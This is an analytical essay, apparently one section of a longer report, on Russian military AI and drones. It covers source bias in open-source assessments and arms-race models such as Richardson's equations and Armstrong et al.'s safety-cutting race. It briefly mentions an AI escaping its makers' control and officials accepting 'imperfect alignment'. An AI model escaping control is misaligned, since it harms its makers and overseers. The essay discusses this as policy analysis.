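The United States has the best AI models, but in the war with Iran it still benefited from the experience of Ukraine, which has far less money. President Trump said in March 2026 that the United States did not need Ukraine's help with drone defence. But Iranian Shaheds did more than a billion dollars' worth of damage to American facilities in the Gulf, and Ukraine's Sky Map system, which directs defences against drones, is now in use at Prince Sultan air base in Saudi Arabia. More than 200 Ukrainian drone pilots had gone to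 the region by March, according to the Kyiv Independent.

However, the Gulf was an unusually easy case, because Iran used the same type of drone that Ukraine had faced for years. That experience is likely to help less against unfamiliar weapons. Bondar told Breaking Defense that Ukrainian developers often train software for one sector of the front and one type of drone, since pictures from a high-flying reconnaissance drone may not suit a low-flying FPV. A model that has to be retrained for the next sector is unlikely to work unchanged on another continent. Schmidt wrote that a drone can go from very effective to useless within months.

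Russian crews have learned to fight over land, along a slow-moving front. In a war over Taiwan, the targets would include warships, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, beyond the range of the Molniya-2 and the usual range of the V2U. Long-range missiles, satellites and the software that links them would probably matter more than cheap drones, and the United States and China are both much stronger than Russia in those technologies.

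The habit of collecting footage, retraining a model and fielding the new version before the enemy adapts should transfer better. Russia would benefit most from this in a war with a European neighbour, where the distances, terrain and jamming would resemble those in Ukraine. In a war over Taiwan, it would be a smaller part of what an army needed to know.

Russia has a lead in experience, but other countries can learn from the war too. American companies gain experience when Ukrainian soldiers use the Hornet or Palantir's software, even though no American troops take part. Kempkey and colleagues describe how Russia, China, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. China could learn from Russia's mistakes through this exchange, and it has the factories to apply the lessons on a larger scale than Russia can.

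## How do Western analysts judge Russian military AI, and where do they go wrong?

Armies keep their software secret, so most Western analysts of Russian military AI write open-source assessments, which rely on public material such as documents, news, social media and recovered equipment. Kateryna Bondar's April 2026 CSIS study of Russian drones, for example, uses no classified information. Bondar compared four kinds of source: official Russian documents, media reports and leaders' statements, posts in more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel. Foreign specialists on the Russian armed forces also helped check technical points.

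Comparing sources works best when they are independent, and sources on Russian military AI often aren't. A manufacturer's boast can appear in a press release, then on a state news agency's site, then in a dozen Telegram channels, and finally in a Ukrainian article that quotes them. An analyst who finds it in all of these places still has no independent confirmation, because every version repeats the manufacturer's claim.

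### Official plans

Decrees, strategies and budgets are good evidence of what Russian leaders want and whom they hold responsible. But the officials who write them want money and need to show Putin that they share his priorities, so they tend to promise a lot. The most relevant documents, including the State Armament Programme, are secret. Outsiders know that in June 2025 Putin ordered officials to focus the new programme on AI and other advanced technology, but they don't know what the defence ministry will buy.

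CSIS partly fills this gap with an assumption. In its summary, it concedes that outsiders can see little of Russia's secret programmes, but calls investment and progress in AI and drones "highly likely to translate directly into military capabilities". Something like that happened at ZALA, which sells drones to civilian agencies as well as to the army. The Molniya is a counterexample, since it began in volunteers' garages, where an analyst who had read only the strategies would have missed it.

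### Kronshtadt's swarm

Company claims show what engineers are working on and what they think the ministry wants to buy. They are much weaker evidence that a product works, because the company is trying to sell it. Kronshtadt, which makes the Orion drone, is the clearest Russian example.

At the Dubai Airshow in 2021, Kronshtadt presented a new workstation for Orion drone operators. Its software was supposed to build a three-dimensional picture of the terrain, including objects that the drone's sensors could not see clearly. The company said Orions in service already had it.

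Kronshtadt also promoted a large combat drone called Grom, which would command up to ten smaller drones in flight. (It called these Molniya, but they are unrelated to the cheap attack drone of the same name.) Drones in the swarm would exchange data, redistribute tasks and replace a lost leader without constant contact with the Grom.

In 2023 Kronshtadt announced that it would develop swarm-control software with another drone maker, which CSIS took as a sign that Kronshtadt's own efforts had failed. The Grom was still in development at the Army-2024 exhibition, where Kronshtadt showed a revised airframe for it. Russia readily tests unfinished weapons in Ukraine, so CSIS concluded from the lack of any confirmed use that the swarm had probably never got beyond the concept stage.

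This argument relies on a lack of reports. That would be weak evidence about software hidden inside a single drone, but somebody would probably have noticed a large combat drone leading ten small ones.

Kronshtadt's finances were failing too. In August 2025, The Moscow Times' *Leading Russian Drone Manufacturer Faces Financial Turmoil* reported that the company was close to bankruptcy and that creditors and suppliers had filed 40 lawsuits against it in three months, for a total of 626.3 million roubles ($7.8 million). By spring 2026, it had faced 154 lawsuits over the past year, for a total of 2.6 billion roubles, according to Militarnyi's *Manufacturer of Russian Orion UAVs on Verge of Bankruptcy*. In late March, another company asked a court to declare Kronshtadt bankrupt over an unpaid debt.

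Militarnyi reports that all the legal claims against Kronshtadt concern supply contracts it had not properly fulfilled, which fits CSIS's view that the company lacked the industrial capacity to build what it had promised. The lawsuits don't prove that the technology failed, because a company with good products can also run out of cash.

CSIS treats the company as a cautionary tale, but still judges the company's skill in image recognition from another of its products, Mushtra-E, which retrains a drone's neural networks on the user's own footage. A description of a product for sale doesn't show that any unit uses it or that the retrained networks recognise more tanks.

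Analysts can also draw further conclusions from a company's claim. ZALA's upgraded Lancets can reportedly hit vulnerable points on many kinds of vehicle, and CSIS infers from this that ZALA has collected a large set of pictures of Ukrainian and Western equipment. The inference is reasonable if the report is true, but it doesn't help confirm the report.

### What engineers and volunteers post

Telegram gives analysts a nearly live view of people trying to make equipment work, which official documents rarely provide. The channels that CSIS monitors include closed and semi-closed groups of civilian engineers, volunteers and developers with military ties. CSIS can use their posts to follow how a design changes, how its makers cope with jamming and parts shortages, and how a successful fix spreads from one unit to another.

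Many of the people who post need donations, customers or followers. A volunteer group raising money has an incentive to show its drone hitting a vehicle and leave out the flights that missed. A blogger angry with the Defence Ministry has the opposite incentive. The number of posts about a drone is also a poor guide to how many of the drones exist, because a new design gives people more to talk about than one soldiers have flown for two years.

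The most informative groups are also the hardest for readers to check, because outsiders cannot open closed channels. CSIS warns that some of its links work only through a virtual private network or from certain countries.

### The drones that come down

Recovered drones are the best evidence about hardware. Specialists can identify the chips and antennas, and sometimes read the software. This is how they found that Orions lacked the computer that advanced AI would need, and that later V2Us had no link to an operator. Ukrainian officials usually control the wreckage and choose what to show. Even if they published everything, the collection would mislead analysts because some drones are more likely to be recovered than others.

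Suppose Russia launches 1,000 drones, 100 of them autonomous, and Ukrainian specialists recover 5 percent of the piloted drones but only 1 percent of the autonomous ones. This could happen because jamming makes some piloted drones crash without exploding, while autonomous drones fly on and destroy themselves.

| | Piloted | Autonomous | Autonomous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | 900 | 100 | 10% |
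| Recovered | 45 | 1 | 2% |
| Described in publications | 3 | 1 | 25% |

The specialists have 46 drones, of which one, or about 2 percent, is autonomous. The true share among Russian drones is 10 percent, so the collection understates it almost fivefold. If analysts then publish studies of that novel drone and only three of the others, a reader who counts the published cases will conclude that a quarter of Russian drones are autonomous, which is two and a half times the true share.

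The table's figure of one recovered autonomous drone is also an average. If each of the 100 autonomous drones has an independent 1 percent chance of being recovered, specialists have a 37 percent chance of finding none and a 26 percent chance of finding two or more. An analyst could therefore report no sign of autonomous drones one month and several the next, even though Russia had launched the same mixture of drones in both months.

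If analysts knew the recovery rates, they could correct for them. Dividing 45 by 0.05 gives 900 piloted drones, and dividing 1 by 0.01 gives 100 autonomous ones. Nobody has published such rates for the real war, and it isn't clear which kind of drone specialists are more likely to recover. Autonomous drones that Russia sends against a city may come down where police can collect them, while many piloted ones lie in fields under fire. If specialists recovered 10 percent of the autonomous drones and 1 percent of the piloted ones, they would have ten autonomous drones and nine piloted ones, which would make autonomy look normal even though only 100 of the 1,000 drones were autonomous.

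One recovered drone can prove that Russia has built a certain type, but even a large collection can't show how common that type is. Ukraine could make its evidence more useful by publishing a full list of the drones that specialists recovered in one area over a set period, including the ordinary ones.

### What Ukrainian soldiers can see

Ukrainian soldiers know better than anyone outside Russia how Russia's drones behave in combat and how its drone tactics have changed. CSIS used its interviews to check claims from Russian sources against this experience. But each soldier sees only part of the front, and someone watching a drone dive towards a truck usually can't tell whether a pilot or a program is steering it.

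Ukrainian officials also have a reason to call Russian drones advanced when asking allies for air defence, and crude when trying to reassure the public, so it helps to ask whether a statement serves the speaker's interest. In CSIS's study, Ukrainian specialists several times made Russian AI look less impressive, for example by doubting that software had steered a Lancet into a sea drone. These doubts deserve extra weight because a country that wants more help against Russian weapons gains little by playing them down.

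### What American intelligence has published

Intelligence agencies can use intercepted messages, satellites and spies, so they could in principle correct some of the biases in public material. But readers see only the conclusions the agencies choose to release, usually without the evidence.

The latest Annual Threat Assessment, published in March (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), calls China "the most capable competitor" in its section on AI and does not mention Russia there. Its pages on Russia list counterspace weapons, hypersonic missiles and undersea systems among the capabilities meant to cancel out American military advantages, but they don't mention AI. In a passage on future warfare, the assessment says that remotely operated or autonomous weapons in Ukraine have cut the time for tactical adaptation to weeks, and it attributes this to both sides.

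The assessment concentrates on the most direct and serious threats to the United States, mainly over the following year. A drone that flies 60 kilometres in Ukraine is not one of them, but American intelligence may still consider Russian military AI important. The assessment's format has also changed. Russia Matters' *US Intel on Russia* notes that the 2025 edition had a separate chapter on Russia, whereas the 2026 edition covers Russia in a chapter on its region and pays it less attention.

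Lieutenant General James Adams, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Posture Hearing* that Russia had "dramatically increased" its production and use of unmanned systems over the past year, and called them cheap and effective. Adams didn't credit AI for this increase, and mentioned Russian AI only in connection with cyberattacks. Adams said Russian hackers were adopting language models that would probably help them automate operations against American networks.

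The US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM) has made a much stronger claim. In December 2025, its *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025) reported that Russia had deployed "a wide array of AI-enabled systems", including loitering munitions, reconnaissance drones, automated targeting tools and electronic warfare equipment. The phrase describes the variety of systems, so their numbers could still be small, and it leaves open how much the AI in each one does. A command that trains soldiers has good reason to tell them about every kind of weapon they might meet, even a rare one.

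### The bomber gap and the missile gap

American officials have badly overestimated Moscow's weapons before. In the mid-1950s, Soviet bombers flew over the crowd at an air display, turned around out of sight and flew over again, so a small group looked like a large one. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, recounts that American intelligence then made increasingly dire predictions. In early 1956 the US Air Force's chief of staff told a Senate committee that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers. The government sped up production of its own B-52 before it learned the estimates were exaggerated.

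*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history, dates the worry about a missile gap to 1957, when the Soviet news agency TASS accurately reported a successful test of an intercontinental missile. The test showed that Soviet engineers could build such a missile, but not how many they had built or would build.

Bird (2013) explains in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the United States had few good sources inside the Soviet Union who could have told it how many missiles the Soviets had. Estimates therefore depended heavily on assumptions, and some of the people making them had a stake in the answer. John D. Gresham, writing for Warfare History Network, found that the views of the armed services' intelligence branches often prevailed over the CIA's analysis. John F. Kennedy took up the "missile gap" in 1958, when he was running for re-election to the Senate.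 In 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop cited "classified intelligence" that the Soviet Union would have up to 1,500 missiles by 1963, compared with 130 for the United States.

According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles at the time of the dispute. When photographs from U-2 spy planes did not show large numbers of them, General Curtis LeMay argued that the missiles were in places the planes had not photographed, which nobody could refute without photographing those places.

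The Soviet R-7 missile needed up to 20 hours of preparation at a fixed site, so the Corona satellites could find and count the sites. In September 1961 US intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 intercontinental missiles, according to Military Wiki. The United States already had far more.

Satellite photographs can't settle arguments about AI in the same way, because they don't show software. An analyst can therefore explain away any lack of evidence by saying that the software is hidden. LeMay's argument had the same weakness. The missile gap also showed that one success is little evidence of how many weapons a country has. The Soviet Union had tested a missile, just as Russia has flown a few drones that appear to choose their own targets.

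### An army that looked stronger, then weaker, than it was

Before February 2022, most Western specialists expected Russia to defeat Ukraine's army quickly. *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), a CSIS study by Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, calls this a failure well beyond normal error because the specialists were so sure of themselves. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) published long excerpts, including the historian Hew Strachan's foreword.

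Strachan blames part of the failure on counting troops and aircraft. On paper, Russia had 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, and 1,857 combat aircraft to 160. But it had gathered only about 175,000 troops on the border, for a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres. The numbers also left out morale and the fact that Ukrainians were defending their own country. British officers who had trained Ukrainian soldiers reported on their work, but the government filed the reports under defence cooperation and did not use them to judge how well Ukraine would fight.

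Another mistake was mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an enemy will act as one's own side would. American analysts expected a devastating air campaign in the style of "shock and awe", which was American doctrine, not Russian. Analysts who make the same mistake about AI could look for large data centres and a network linking every weapon, which is how the Pentagon imagines military AI, and overlook homing software on a plywood drone.

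Cohen and O'Brien also describe a small community of specialists who had similar training, worked at similar institutes and constantly cited one another. Some of the same people studied Russian AI. Strachan quotes an article that Michael Kofman and Jeffrey Edmonds wrote just before the invasion of Ukraine, which said it was "impractical for the country's inferior force to mount an effective defence". Edmonds was also the first author of CNA's study of Russian AI. This does not discredit the study, which was quite cautious about Russian technology. But a reader in 2021 who consulted several experts on the Russian military may have heard fewer independent opinions than it seemed.

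In *Strange Debacle*, Dougherty (2022), a former Pentagon adviser, partly defends the analysts, arguing that they knew about Russia's weaknesses in logistics and command but assumed that its generals would plan around them. Instead, Russia attacked on several fronts without one overall commander and sent small units forward without support, contrary to its own doctrine. On this view, analysts had judged the army's capabilities more accurately than its behaviour.

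Cohen and O'Brien reply that the supply problems and the tactics that exposed Russian columns to ambush would have been much the same under a better plan. They also found no evidence that the general staff had objected to the plan it was given. Even if Dougherty is right about the plan, the specialists' certainty is hard to excuse, because a forecast that depends on the enemy following its own doctrine should include that condition.

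O'Brien had made similar criticisms in The Atlantic early in the war, so the study is partly one side's account of an ongoing dispute. Strachan mentions that the political scientist Bettina Renz, who also studied the failure, was more forgiving because war is so unpredictable.

After the invasion stalled, analysts risked making the opposite mistake and underestimating Russia. *Start with the Political* (War on the Rocks, April 2022) warned against drawing sweeping conclusions about Russian military power from the first weeks. That June, Dougherty warned that it would be foolhardy to discount Russian forces, because they would do better when defending positions close to their own territory.

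In *Assessing Russian Military Adaptation in 2023*, Kofman (2024) found that Russian forces had become more flexible and effective in defence, although their insistence on holding forward positions and counterattacking led to heavy losses. According to a machine-translated article on the Ukrainian site UFPA, the army learned from researchers who studied the results of battles, read commanders' logs, interviewed soldiers, and sent reports to headquarters, military academies and defence companies. As a result, Russia changed its command structure and tactics, made its supply system harder to destroy, and improved its precision targeting and electronic warfare.

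By August 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) credited Russian drone tactics with "important advantages on the battlefield". CNA's gloomy view of Russian AI and autonomy in September 2022 gave little reason to expect this. But the evidence that analysts overrated Russia before the invasion is much stronger than the evidence that they underrated it afterwards. Nobody seems to have collected the pessimistic forecasts of 2022 and checked them as thoroughly as Cohen and O'Brien checked the optimistic ones.

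### Who gains from alarm?

Research institutes and defence companies can profit when Russia looks dangerous. Cohen and O'Brien write that the US Defense Department, "with its vested interests", paid for much of the government-funded research on Russia, and that researchers had "considerable disincentive to underplay Russian capabilities". An office that promotes military AI can also strengthen its case for funding by commissioning a study of a rival's work on it. Adams described foreign threats at a budget hearing. Companies that sell drones, or equipment for shooting them down, can benefit even more directly.

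CSIS recommends a national American effort on drones and AI, and evidence of Russian success helps that argument. This incentive is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't show that they are false. The same study also describes Kronshtadt's swarm as a failure and the Orion as an ordinary piloted drone, findings that CSIS would have left out if it only wanted to frighten its readers.

Those who lean towards alarm argue that underestimating an enemy is much worse than overestimating one. Dougherty writes that overestimating wastes money or opportunities, while underestimating leads to catastrophe, as Russia was finding out in Ukraine. According to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, American intelligence officers reasoned similarly during the Cold War and leaned towards the most plausible worst case. The argument is strong for drones. A commander who assumed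 that every Russian drone needed a radio link might protect a city with only jammers and radio detectors, which would do nothing against a drone without an antenna.

But overestimating Russia was dangerous in 2022. According to Cohen and O'Brien, some analysts had argued for years against giving Ukraine crucial military aid because they thought Ukraine would lose too quickly for the aid to matter. After the invasion, some of Ukraine's friends held back advanced weapons partly for the same reason. If this is right, exaggerating Russian strength probably led to Ukrainian deaths. It also reduced arms deliveries, the opposite of what one would expect if analysts exaggerated threats to sell weapons.

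Much of the trouble comes from combining two estimates in one. According to the CIA history, nobody directly asked whether American policy should prepare for the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one, so intelligence officers sometimes decided for themselves by shading their estimates upwards. An analyst of Russian AI could instead estimate both how many autonomous drones Russia probably launches in a month and the highest number the evidence allows. Policymakers could then decide how much to spend on protection against the higher number.

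Cohen and O'Brien also want outsiders to keep a record of forecasts and confront analysts with their errors. They found that the specialists who were most wrong about the invasion remained prominent and influential.

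## How can belief in a rival's progress drive an arms race?

If the United States overestimates Russian military AI and builds more weapons in response, Russia may build more too, which would make the original estimate look more accurate than it was. This is an example of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own defence make another feel threatened and respond in kind. John Herz coined the term in 1950, and Robert Jervis later worked out much of the theory.

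Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, attributes Germany's interest in chemical weapons in the First World War partly to fear of French work on poison gas. Gas then made soldiers on both sides suffer more without giving either side a significant military advantage.

### Jervis's two models

In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. Each knows that its own weapons are for defence and assumes that the other knows this too, so it takes the other's build-up as a sign of hostility. It arms in reply, which seems to confirm the other's fears. Both end up poorer and less safe. The remedy is reassurance, for example by holding back or buying weapons useful only for defence.

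In the deterrence model, one state wants to take something by force and looks for weakness in its rival. If the rival holds back from arming, the aggressor concludes that an attack would succeed, so in this model arming prevents war. The usual examples are the appeasement of Hitler for failed deterrence and the outbreak of war in 1914 for a spiral.

The two models imply opposite responses to the same event, such as a rival's test of a new drone. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models playing against one another in simulated nuclear crises, quotes both kinds of reasoning. Claude wrote that the two sides might be "misreading defensive preparations" as plans for a first strike. The study also quotes a warning that backing down would teach "every rival worldwide" that pressure works.

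Beliefs matter more in some rivalries than in others. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) notes that Jervis analysed the security dilemma as two games. In a stag hunt, a state prefers restraint as long as it expects its rival to hold back too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it is better off arming whatever the rival does.

Suppose a state in a stag hunt values mutual restraint at 4, arming alone at 3, mutual arming at 2 and being the only one to hold back at 0. If the state thinks its rival will arm with probability p, the expected value of restraint is 4(1 − p) and that of arming is 3(1 − p) + 2p. Restraint is better only if p is below one third. An intelligence report that raises the state's estimate of p from 20 to 40 percent would therefore lead it to arm, even if the rival had done nothing.

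If arming alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The state then arms at any value of p, so the alarming report doesn't change its decision.

Arming in response to a rival isn't always a mistake. As Scharre recounts, the political scientist Charles Glaser pointed out that making a rival less secure can be useful because it may deter an attack. Glaser reserves "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that is poorly matched to the dangers a state faces. Belfield and a co-author warn in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new “arms races”* that claims about an adversary's capabilities can lead to this kind of build-up.

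### Which model fits Russia?

The deterrence model predicts that Russia will attack where it expects little resistance and take advantage of other countries' restraint. The spiral model predicts that Russia will build up its forces after its rivals do and slow down when it feels safer. Records of what Russian leaders say to one another would be the best evidence, but outsiders are unlikely to see many of them soon.

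The invasion of Ukraine supports the deterrence model. Ukraine was the weaker side and was not about to attack Russia. Russia invaded anyway, apparently expecting a quick victory. More Ukrainian weapons, or a more accurate Russian view of Ukraine's strength, might have prevented the war.

Russia's government says it invaded Ukraine in response to NATO's expansion. Its fear of NATO may be partly sincere, but that would not make invading a weaker neighbour defensive. A state can be aggressive towards one country and afraid of another, so the deterrence model could fit Russia's relations with Ukraine while the spiral model fits some of its dealings with the United States.

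The invasion is weaker evidence of why Russia puts AI in its drones. Ukrainian jamming and the loss of Starlink gave Russian forces a practical reason to do so, whatever their leaders think of American AI. Russia's resistance to binding rules on autonomous weapons doesn't show whether it is motivated by aggression or fear. An aggressor would want to avoid limits on its weapons, but a frightened state might also refuse them because it expected others to cheat.

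A better test would be what Russia does when a rival accepts a limit that Russia can verify. If Russia matched the limit, that would support the spiral model. If it used the opportunity to get ahead, that would support the deterrence model.

### A worked example of an arms race

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with a pair of equations. In his model, a state's arms spending x changes over time according to

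dx/dt = ky − ax + g

where y is the rival's spending, k is how strongly the state reacts to it, a is how much the cost of its own arms holds it back, and g stands for grievances or ambitions that do not depend on the rival's weapons. The rival has an equation of the same kind. A state's spending stops changing when x = (k/a)y + g/a.

In a simple model with invented numbers, each side spends $10 billion plus half of what it *believes* the other spends.

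| Beliefs | A settles at | B settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 20 | 20 |
| A overestimates B by half, B is right | 28 | 24 |
| Both overestimate by half | 40 | 40 |
| A sees double, B is right | 40 | 30 |
| Both see double | no ceiling | no ceiling |

When each side correctly judges the other's spending, each spends 10 plus half of the other's 20, which is 20. That is twice what each would spend if it ignored the other, so an arms race can happen without either side misjudging its rival.

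If A overestimates B's spending by half and B makes no such error, B's spending of 24 looks like 36 to A, so A spends 10 plus half of 36, or 28. B sees the 28 correctly and spends 10 plus half of that, or 24. A's error has raised B's spending by a fifth, from 20 to 24, even though B's information is perfect.

Errors on both sides reinforce each other. An error by one side raises total spending from 40 to 52, but the same error by both raises it to 80. Each side wants to spend 10 plus half of what it thinks its rival spends, so if both think their rival spends twice what it really does, each always wants to spend 10 more than the other. Starting from 20 each, their spending rises to 30, 40, 50 and so on.

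The model leaves out that real states run short of money, learn from better intelligence and face several rivals at once. It also leaves out domestic reasons for buying weapons, such as keeping a factory open. It counts a pound spent on a useless weapon the same as a pound spent on a good one, and it predicts spending rather than war.

It also leaves out intentions. If both sides underestimate each other by half, each settles at about 13.3. This is a welcome saving if both only want to be safe, but it could be a disaster if one is planning an attack.

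### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Large errors in judging a rival's strength are more likely with AI than with most weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Two states could therefore reach different conclusions about the balance of power, and both could enter a war expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues focus mainly on US-Chinese competition over frontier AI, but drones raise the same problem.

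Suppose Russia has 10,000 drones with a computer powerful enough to choose targets, but has installed the necessary software on only 1,000. Ukrainian specialists can learn from wreckage what the computer can run, and a planner who assumes the worst will prepare for 10,000 autonomous drones. Russia could then reach that number by updating the other 9,000, without building more drones. Photographs of launch sites settled the missile gap debate, but these drones would look the same in a photograph before and after the update.

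Because drone software is easy to update, Russia would also find it hard to reassure its rivals. Even if it let inspectors examine the software on every drone, it could install a new version after they left. A limit on powerful onboard computers would be easier to check.

Governments and manufacturers add to the confusion. They are often vague about how loitering munitions find targets and whether armies have used them without human oversight, according to Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. The researchers think "human-in-the-loop" is losing its meaning, because it can now describe a person who presses a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing.

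A paper by people who warn against an arms race says that loitering munitions typically need no human control after launch. The evidence shows less autonomy in Russia's Lancet, whose crews choose the target. Vague information can lead even such people to overstate what a weapon can do.

Anyone who wants to show that a rival is ahead can also choose from many measures. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* lists deployed systems, research spending, manufacturing and business adoption, and notes that a careful selection can support any story.

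### When racers cut safety

A state that thinks a rival is catching up may also take more risks with its own technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with several teams competing to create the first very powerful AI.

Each team has an ability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

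A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward that rival. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the parameter μ is large, ability matters more to winning than cutting corners does.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If n teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or complete safety if this is above 1. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

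| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity usually make the race more dangerous. More information usually does too, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks. But when enmity is low and ability counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's ability than only their own.

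This need not conflict with the Richardson example, in which accurate beliefs keep spending down, because the uninformed teams in this model aren't mistaken. They know the range of possible abilities and allow for it.

A false belief about a rival's progress can also be dangerous. When everyone's ability is known, the leading team sets its safety at its lead divided by e. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.8, the team sets its safety at 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If the team wrongly thought its lead was only 0.4, it would cut its safety to 0.4 and the risk would rise to 60 percent, even though no rival had come any closer.

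Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in a similar race. They paired participants and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or drawing the race.

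Contrary to the main predictions, neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent nor players' general attitude to risk significantly affected how often they chose the unsafe option. In a further analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80 to 90 percent higher after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

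Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. Because the players responded to what their opponents had really done, the experiment also doesn't show how people react to a false report about a rival.

Some officials openly accept the trade-off between speed and safety. According to Lawfare, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "speed wins" in military AI and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what people intend.

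However, armed forces can cut corners without pressure from a rival. Scharre describes how the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that can take off like a helicopter, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. The effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline.

### Do drones fit the safety model?

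The model of Armstrong and colleagues suits frontier AI much better than drones. It assumes a finish line, a single winner and a disaster that is equally bad for every team. A race to build the first AI far more capable than people might meet these conditions, although experts dispute whether the winner's advantage would last. Drone development has no finish line, because Russia and Ukraine can make each other's designs obsolete within months. When a drone malfunctions, its owner usually loses only that drone.

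A later model, in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), is closer to the drone war. Teams compete over many rounds and share each round's benefits according to their speed. If a disaster occurs, only the teams that took risks lose their benefits. A team that ignored safety may also gain nothing from a round if others find out.

An army with unreliable drones suffers some of the harm itself, because it wastes weapons and may hit its own soldiers. But when a Russian drone failed to get around a building in Zaporizhzhia, people near a petrol station died. Neither model includes bystanders' losses. An army that cares little about civilians has good reason to test whether its drones hit anything, but much less reason to test whether they can tell a bus from a military truck.

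### Is "AI arms race" the right name?

Scharre, an analyst at CNAS, objects to the phrase "arms race" because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon, and most of its uses are civilian.

Scharre's other main objection concerns military spending. He uses political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which an arms race requires countries of roughly comparable strength to increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a December 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition"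 instead of an arms race.

Heather Roff, a researcher then at the University of Cambridge, thinks the phrase is also dangerous. In a passage quoted in Mecklin's *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* (2019), Roff argues that treating competition across whole economies as a military matter could lead to policies that "escalate rivalry between states" and make conflict more likely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling because it justifies the behaviour that makes states insecure.

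Scharre's first objection is convincing for AI as a whole but not for every use of it, since a drone that chooses its targets is plainly a weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI in general but agree that a technology race could include an arms race in military applications.

The budget figures are weaker evidence than they seem because they show AI's share of spending in a given year, whereas Wallace's test concerns growth. Spending on AI weapons could double every year for several years and still be a small part of the Pentagon's budget. Spending is also a poor measure of a technology that can make a drone several times as effective for $100.

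Wallace's definition fits Russia and the United States badly, since they are far from equal in AI. Russia and Ukraine are a closer match in drones, and Dasdan uses their rapid escalation to illustrate competitive pressure. But they are at war and buy drones to use against each other, so they would build huge numbers even if each knew exactly what the other had.

Scharre accepts that "arms race" could fit in a broader sense, borrowed from biology, in which predators and prey keep adapting to one another. His example is speed. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-highest official, asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if its competitors let machines make decisions and the machines proved faster, "even if they're bad". If each side automates more to keep up, both could lose control of the fighting without either gaining an advantage.

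Another objection, from Grace (2026) in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, is that AI development is not clearly an arms race because going fast may not benefit even the one who does it. An AI that escapes its makers' control would harm them too. This objection is stronger for frontier AI than for drones, since a drone unit that adapts faster than its enemy clearly benefits.

Roff's warning is sound if the spiral model applies, since alarming language could then provoke a build-up that nobody wants. If the deterrence model applies, avoiding the phrase "arms race" won't remove the danger, and a government that plays down a real military competition may arm too late. Officials can take a rival's weapons seriously without exaggerating them, which is easier when they name the weapon that worries them instead of "AI".

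Even a real arms race need not end in war. Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that wars such as the one in Ukraine speed up military AI development, but much less sure that this makes a war between great powers more likely. They note that arms races are most dangerous between countries that are already rivals, such as the United States and China. However, cheap drones now inflict very heavy losses on massed attacks by armoured vehicles, which may favour the defender.

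Jervis thought the security dilemma was mildest when defence had the advantage and when defensive weapons looked different from offensive ones. Drones may give defence the advantage, but defensive drones hardly look different from offensive ones, because the same model can stop an advancing tank or attack a city.

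## Has fear of a rival's military AI changed what states do?

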